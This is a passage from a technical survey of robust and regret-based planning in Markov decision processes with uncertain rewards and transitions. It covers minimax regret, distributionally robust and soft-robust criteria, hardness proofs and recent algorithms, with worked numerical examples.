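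This seems to be the strongest practical argument for regret in this early work. Unlike worst-case reward, maximum regret bounds how much the planner could still gain by learning the true rewards, so it also shows when to stop asking about them.

### The mean and variance of regret

Xu and Mannor also studied a version for planners who have a probability distribution over the rewards. The regret P*(r) − r·x is then a random number, and the planner minimizes β times its mean plus (1 − β) times its variance, for some weight β between 0 and 1. The mean is E[P*] − E[r]·x, and the variance is

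Var(P*) − 2 Cov(P*, r)ᵀx + xᵀCov(r)x

Dropping the terms that don't depend on x leaves the following problem over the polytope of frequencies:

minimize (1 − β)[ xᵀCov(r)x − 2 Cov(P*, r)ᵀx ] − β E[r]ᵀx

The quadratic term xᵀCov(r)x is the variance of r·x, so it can't be negative. The objective is therefore convex, and standard solvers can minimize it in polynomial time. The planner can estimate the coefficients by sampling reward vectors and solving an ordinary MDP for each.

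The program printed in Xu's thesis has different coefficients, which don't match the expansion in the proof. It has E[rrᵀ] in place of Cov(r) and omits the factor 2. If the rewards are known exactly, the correct objective maximizes total reward, but the printed one also penalizes the square of the total and may choose a worse policy. Xu's conclusion that the problem is tractable still holds with the correct coefficients.

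Suppose A and B give independent rewards drawn uniformly from their ranges. Both rewards average 1.5, so every mixture has the same mean regret, and the variance of regret is smallest when the planner chooses each action half the time. A planner who minimized the variance of the reward instead would choose A only 10% of the time, because its reward varies more. Choosing B so often makes the reward steadier but leads to large regret when A's reward is high.

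This version is tractable because it first averages over all runs under the same rewards, which gives the linear expression r·x. It therefore ignores chance variation within a run. In 2011, Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that maximizing the mean reward under a limit on the variance of a single run's cumulative reward is NP-hard in some cases, even when the model is fully known. Two policies with the same state-action frequencies can have different variances, because the frequencies record only the expected number of visits.

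### The menu objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a classic objection to minimax regret in 1954: adding an option can change the planner's choice between the options already there. Suppose the planner gets a third action C, which pays between −6 and 4. If the planner chooses the three actions with probabilities a, b and c, the maximum regret is the largest of three numbers:

- 2b + 9c, when A turns out best
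- 2a + 8c, when B turns out best
- 4a + 3b, when C turns out best

The minimax-regret policy is now 90% B and 10% C, with a maximum regret of 2.7. It no longer includes A, although nothing about A or B has changed. C can beat A by up to 4 but B by only up to 3, so missing out on C can cause more regret with A than with B.

The same thing happens if the planner isn't allowed to randomize. Without C, A and B both have a maximum regret of 2. Adding C raises A's to 4 and B's to only 3, so the planner prefers B, even though C has a maximum regret of 9 and the planner would never choose it.

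The new policy also does poorly on the 2006 criteria of nominal and worst-case reward. If the best guess for C is −1, the middle of its range, the policy has a nominal reward of 1.25 and a worst-case reward of 0.3. Always choosing B is better on both, with 1.5 and 1. A minimax-regret policy can therefore lie well off the Pareto frontier.

Defenders reply that regret is supposed to depend on what was possible. As Regan and Boutilier put it, a policy is penalized under a reward vector only if another policy would have done better under that same vector. If C is available and may pay 4, a planner who always chooses B may earn 3 less than was possible, and an investor's clients might well complain about that.

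This is a good reply when someone will compare the result with the best option in hindsight. It is less convincing for a planner who only cares about the reward itself, since adding C doesn't reduce A's reward. The reply also doesn't quite fit the investor who wants to beat the market, because a market index is a fixed benchmark, not the best portfolio in hindsight. With a fixed benchmark policy, new options don't change the standard, and maximizing the guaranteed lead over it only requires solving a linear program. But if the benchmark is optimal for even one possible reward vector, no policy can guarantee a positive lead, and the planner may as well copy the benchmark.

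## 2010 to 2026: uncertain transitions, softer worst cases and new regret algorithms

The 2006 method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the best compromise may then depend on the path taken. Xu and Mannor responded by changing the criterion, and published the new one in 2010 in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Xu's thesis contains an earlier version with the proofs.

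### A coin toss in every state

The planner now specifies two sets for each state: an inner set of likely parameter values and an outer set of all possible ones. The parameters are random, with an unknown distribution. The planner assumes only that they are independent across states, always lie in the outer set, and lie in the inner set with probability at least λ. The planner then maximizes expected reward under the worst distribution that fits these assumptions. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary robust planning.

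Xu defends this criterion with a theorem from decision theory, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The axioms don't determine the set, so they support the general form of the criterion but not these particular assumptions.

For a problem with finitely many stages, the value of a state is

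V(s) = max over q of [ λ · min over the inner set of E(r + V(s′)) + (1 − λ) · min over the outer set of E(r + V(s′)) ]

where q gives the probability of each action. Nature's worst distribution is a weighted coin toss in each state, which picks the worst inner point with probability λ and the worst outer point otherwise. Since every state has its own coin, the path to a state reveals nothing about what will happen there, and a single number V(s′) sums up the future. Xu shows that the recursion takes polynomial time if the sets are convex and the planner can quickly test whether a point belongs to them. If they are polytopes, each step is a linear program.

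In Xu and Mannor's counterexample from 2006, the planner chooses in s₅ between a safe 5 and a risky action that earns 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. With λ = 0.5, the risky action is worth 6, so s₅ is worth 6. State s₂ earns 10 under the nominal model and leads to s₅ in the worst case, so it is worth 8. State s₃ always leads to s₅ and is worth 6. The start is therefore worth 7, and the best policy always takes the risk. The table compares this with the 2006 criterion, halved so that both columns are averages:

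| Policy in s₅ | One coin for the whole model (2006) | One coin per state (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 6.5 | 7 |
| Safe after s₂, risky after s₃ | 6.75 | 6.75 |

If one coin is flipped for the whole model, a planner that arrives from s₂ can be certain that the worst case holds everywhere and should become careful, but if each state has its own coin, the planner learns nothing about s₅. The 2010 method is fast because it assumes a separate coin for each state, which suits a planner whose errors in different states have separate causes.

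When the planner knows the transitions, the two criteria coincide, because the expected total is a sum of one term per state and each term depends only on that state's own coin. So the 2006 weight λ, which expresses a preference, can also be read as a lower bound on the probability that a reward equals its best guess.

The 2010 criterion can still be pessimistic in long problems. With λ = 0.9 and 100 stages, Nature picks the worst outer point about ten times. In infinite-horizon problems, Nature also makes a new random draw at every visit to the same state.

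### The original tradeoff is NP-hard

Xu and Mannor's claim that the 2006 tradeoff is intractable with uncertain transitions still needed a proof. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik report that maximizing the average reward over several models is NP-hard. The 2006 problem differs because it combines one nominal model with the worst case over a set around it.

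A reduction from Subset Product shows that the 2006 problem is NP-hard too. Subset Product is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ multiply to exactly B. In the reduction, a run has n stages, one for each number. At stage i, one action continues the run with probability 1/kᵢ. The other has a nominal probability of 1/kᵢ² of continuing it, but the true probability can be anywhere from 1/kᵢ² to 1. A run that stops early earns 0 and one that gets through every stage earns −1, so the worst case for the second action is a continuation probability of 1.

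Let K be the product of all the numbers and m the product of those where the planner picks the uncertain action. The nominal reward is −1/(Km), the worst-case reward is −m/K, and the weighted sum is

−[ λ/m + (1 − λ)m ] / K

At λ = B²/(1 + B²), this sum reaches its upper limit of −2B/[(1 + B²)K] only if m = B. A fast method for finding the best compromise would therefore solve Subset Product. Neither memory nor randomizing helps, because a stage can be reached only by getting through all the earlier ones. So Xu and Mannor's claim was right, even for rectangular uncertainty with a separate interval for each probability.

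In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2018), Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues searched for deterministic, memoryless policies that are Pareto efficient for the worst, average and best case together. Their heuristic starts from the best policy for each case and changes the action in one state at a time. They tested it on a queue whose servers can be switched off to save energy. The heuristic never took more than 330 seconds, and in nearly all cases its policies matched or beat every policy that a general-purpose evolutionary algorithm found in 1,000 seconds. As with uncertain rewards, there can be too many efficient policies to list.

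### Limiting how much goes wrong together

Rectangular uncertainty lets every parameter take its worst value at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) allows at most D deviations from the nominal model. Setting D = 0 gives nominal planning, and a large enough D gives ordinary robust planning.

In the first of their two versions, Nature chooses the deviating states in advance and the planner never observes them. This problem is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain. In the second version, Nature decides stage by stage and the planner sees each deviation after it happens. Backward induction then works if the planner also tracks the number d of deviations that Nature has left:

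V(s,d) = max over a of the smaller of:

- the nominal reward plus the expected value of V(s′,d)
- the lowest reward plus expected value of V(s′,d − 1) over the uncertainty set

The second option is available to Nature only while d is at least 1.

Under this rule with D = 1, the best policy for the 2006 counterexample is the reverse of the best policy under the 2006 criterion. If the system reaches s₅ through s₂, Nature has already used its one deviation, so the planner takes the risky action and earns 8. If it comes through s₃, Nature still has a deviation left, so the planner plays safe and earns 5. The value at the start state is 6.5. Whether a planner should become more careful after bad luck, less careful or neither depends on how the errors are linked.

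Mannor and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that deviations are rare and independent. If each of 100 stages deviates with probability 5%, their formula gives a limit of 13 deviations that holds with 99% probability, while an exact calculation gives 11. But if deviations are independent, a new one is just as likely after the limit is reached, when the policy no longer allows for one. The policy is therefore sound as a plan made at the start, but less safe than it seems late in a run with many deviations.

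Mannor and colleagues tested the second version on a store that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers normally arrive each day, but occasionally there is a rush of 20. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of three rush probabilities. The policy did about as well as one that knew the rush probability when D was close to the expected number of rushes, and worse when D was 0 or 100. The simulated rushes were independent, as the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how the policy performs when one rush makes another more likely.

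Another way to link the parameters is to make them depend on shared factors. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each set of transition probabilities as a fixed mixture of a few factors, each of which is a distribution over next states. Only the factors are uncertain, and Nature chooses each one separately. Nature therefore can't choose transition probabilities independently for two states that depend on the same factor. The planner can still compute a robust policy efficiently, and a deterministic one always exists.

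### Averaging over the bad models

A single extreme model determines the worst-case reward. Lobo and colleagues replace it with an average over many bad models. They study planning from logged data, where the planner can't experiment. From the data they derive a probability distribution over transition models, draw a sample of models and calculate a policy's expected reward under each. With λ again as the weight on ordinary performance, their soft-robust criterion is

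λ · (mean over all models) + (1 − λ) · (mean over the worst share of models)

The second mean is the conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance. Equivalently, Nature may change the probabilities of the models within limits. If λ = 0.5 and the worst share is 30%, Nature can cut the probability of any model by up to half or raise it to at most 2.17 times its original value.

The same model holds for the whole run, so a policy with memory can learn from earlier outcomes. For example, a cancer patient's reaction to the first treatments can help predict how the patient will react to later ones. This realistic assumption makes the problem NP-hard. Lobo and colleagues give a mixed-integer program for small problems and a faster approximation that makes the uncertainty rectangular.

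They also point out that a planner who picks the policy with the highest nominal reward, its reward under an estimated model, tends to pick one whose reward is inflated by estimation errors. The policy's true reward is therefore lower on average than predicted, a bias called the optimizer's curse. Lobo and colleagues prove that averaging over the models removes this bias if the planner's probabilities are right. In a test with five states and 100 observations, planning on the estimated model consistently overestimated reward, while their method did not. The nominal end of the 2006 frontier may therefore look better than it is.

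In a pest-control problem with 51 population levels, they had 300 observed transitions and sampled 100 models. The nominal policy had the highest mean return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. As they varied λ, their policies gave better combinations of mean and bad-case return than earlier robust methods. In a simulation of chemotherapy, putting more weight on the bad models improved the bad-case return on the 100 models used for planning, but this pattern didn't quite hold on 50 new models. So changing λ is not guaranteed to give the expected protection, at least when the planner works from a limited sample of models.

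### Minimax regret with uncertain transitions

Xu and Mannor's 2009 regret algorithms require known transitions. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues published the first methods without this restriction in 2013, in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They sample complete models, solve each one, and use a mixed-integer program to find a policy that minimizes the largest regret over the sample. Because each model is sampled whole, it keeps the links between states. To cover more possibilities with fewer models, they choose ones whose optimal policies differ as much as possible.

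They tested this on a 4 × 4 grid with uncertain obstacles and rewards. With 15 models chosen from 250, the regret on the sample differed from the regret on all 250 by less than 10%. But the maximum regret over a sample can never exceed the true maximum and may be lower, so a rare model missing from the sample could still cause large regret.

Ahmed and colleagues also proposed a faster substitute, cumulative expected regret, which compares each action with the highest immediate reward in the same state. Minimizing it can lead to a poor choice. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while another gives 0 now and 10 later. The substitute assigns a regret of 0 to the first action and 1 to the second, so minimizing it selects the first action, whose true regret is 9. In their tests, Ahmed and colleagues found no correlation between the regret of policies that minimize the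 substitute and the regret of policies that minimize regret itself.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, corrected this by comparing long-run values. They use costs and runs that end at a goal. In terms of rewards, with V* as the value of the best policy, an action's shortfall is

gap(s,a) = V*(s) − [ r(s,a) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

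and the regret of a policy π from state s is

regret(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [ gap(s,a) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) · regret(s′) ]

This is exact for a known model. When the model is uncertain, Rigter and colleagues let Nature pick the model that maximizes the bracket at every step. They state that the result is still exact if the uncertainties are independent, but this is wrong because V* depends on the whole model, including parameters used at other steps.

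Suppose the planner can stop for a reward of 1 or go on to a second choice, between an action that yields 0 and one that yields an unknown u between 0 and 1. A policy that goes on and takes the 0 has a regret of 1, whatever u is. The recursion gives 2 because it takes the worst u separately at each choice. At the first it uses u = 0, so going on seems to lose 1, and at the second it uses u = 1, so taking the 0 seems to lose another 1. The recursion also ignores the benefit of randomizing. In the earlier example with actions A and B, it gives a regret of 2, although tossing a coin between them guarantees at most 1. The method therefore computes an upper limit on maximum regret.

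For linked uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues let the model change only every n steps. Multiplying n by a whole number never loosens the limit and often tightens it, but computing time can grow extremely fast with n. They tested the method on disaster rescue, choosing among three treatments over a week, and steering an underwater glider through the Norwegian Sea with 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. They measured each policy's actual maximum regret over the sampled models, so the error in the theory doesn't affect these results. Their policies generally had lower regret than the alternatives, and larger n helped. An exact program for deterministic, memoryless policies also did well, but it didn't solve the medical problems within ten minutes.

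In August 2026, Lutz and colleagues studied a version of the problem in which the planner learns the true model shortly before the run but can prepare only k policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, may find out which roads are blocked before setting off, but can't train for every possible map. The aim is to choose the k policies so that, whichever model is true, the best of them has low regret.

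Their exact algorithm, KAPS, uses an outer search to divide the possible models into k groups and an inner search to find one policy for each group. It drops a branch as soon as it can show that no policy there will beat the best one found so far.

Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS, with k = 1, to earlier methods on 13 problems, allowing five minutes for each. KAPS had the lowest regret or tied for it on 11 problems and was within 0.01 of the best on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues. On the smaller disaster-rescue problem, KAPS had a regret of 0.34, compared with 0.56 for that program and 0.57 for the three-step version of Rigter and colleagues' method.

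Adding a second policy made the largest difference. It cut regret from 5.92 to zero in a power-management problem with six possible models, and from 1 to zero in a small grid with seven possible layouts of holes. These gains depend on identifying the true model in time. When that is possible, two specialized policies may be much better than one compromise.

### How large the tradeoff can be

Goyal and Grand-Clement compared nominal and robust policies in two numerical examples. Small changes in the parameters could greatly reduce the reward of the nominal policy. The robust policy from their factor model improved the worst case and kept a reasonable nominal reward, which was higher than that of a robust policy based on rectangular uncertainty. Part of the usual loss in nominal reward therefore comes from preparing for combinations of errors that can't occur.

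Other problems have a much larger gap. Suppose a machine can run fast for a reward of 1 per stage or slowly for 0.9, with γ = 0.99. Under the nominal model it never breaks, so running fast earns 100 and running slowly earns 90. In the worst case, running fast breaks the machine for good with probability 0.01 per stage, and its expected reward falls to about 50. Compared with running slowly, the nominal policy earns 10 more under the nominal model and about 40 less in the worst case. An error of 1 − γ in a single probability here causes a loss of roughly 0.4/(1 − γ), which grows in proportion to the effective length of the problem.

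The loss is so large because a breakdown is permanent and the planner misses all later rewards, so it doesn't conflict with the milder results. If a repair took only five stages, running fast would still earn about 95 in the worst case and be the better choice under both models. The machine in Xu and Mannor's maintenance tests could be replaced at a known cost, which may be one reason moving from one end of their frontier to the other changed each cost by only about 12%.
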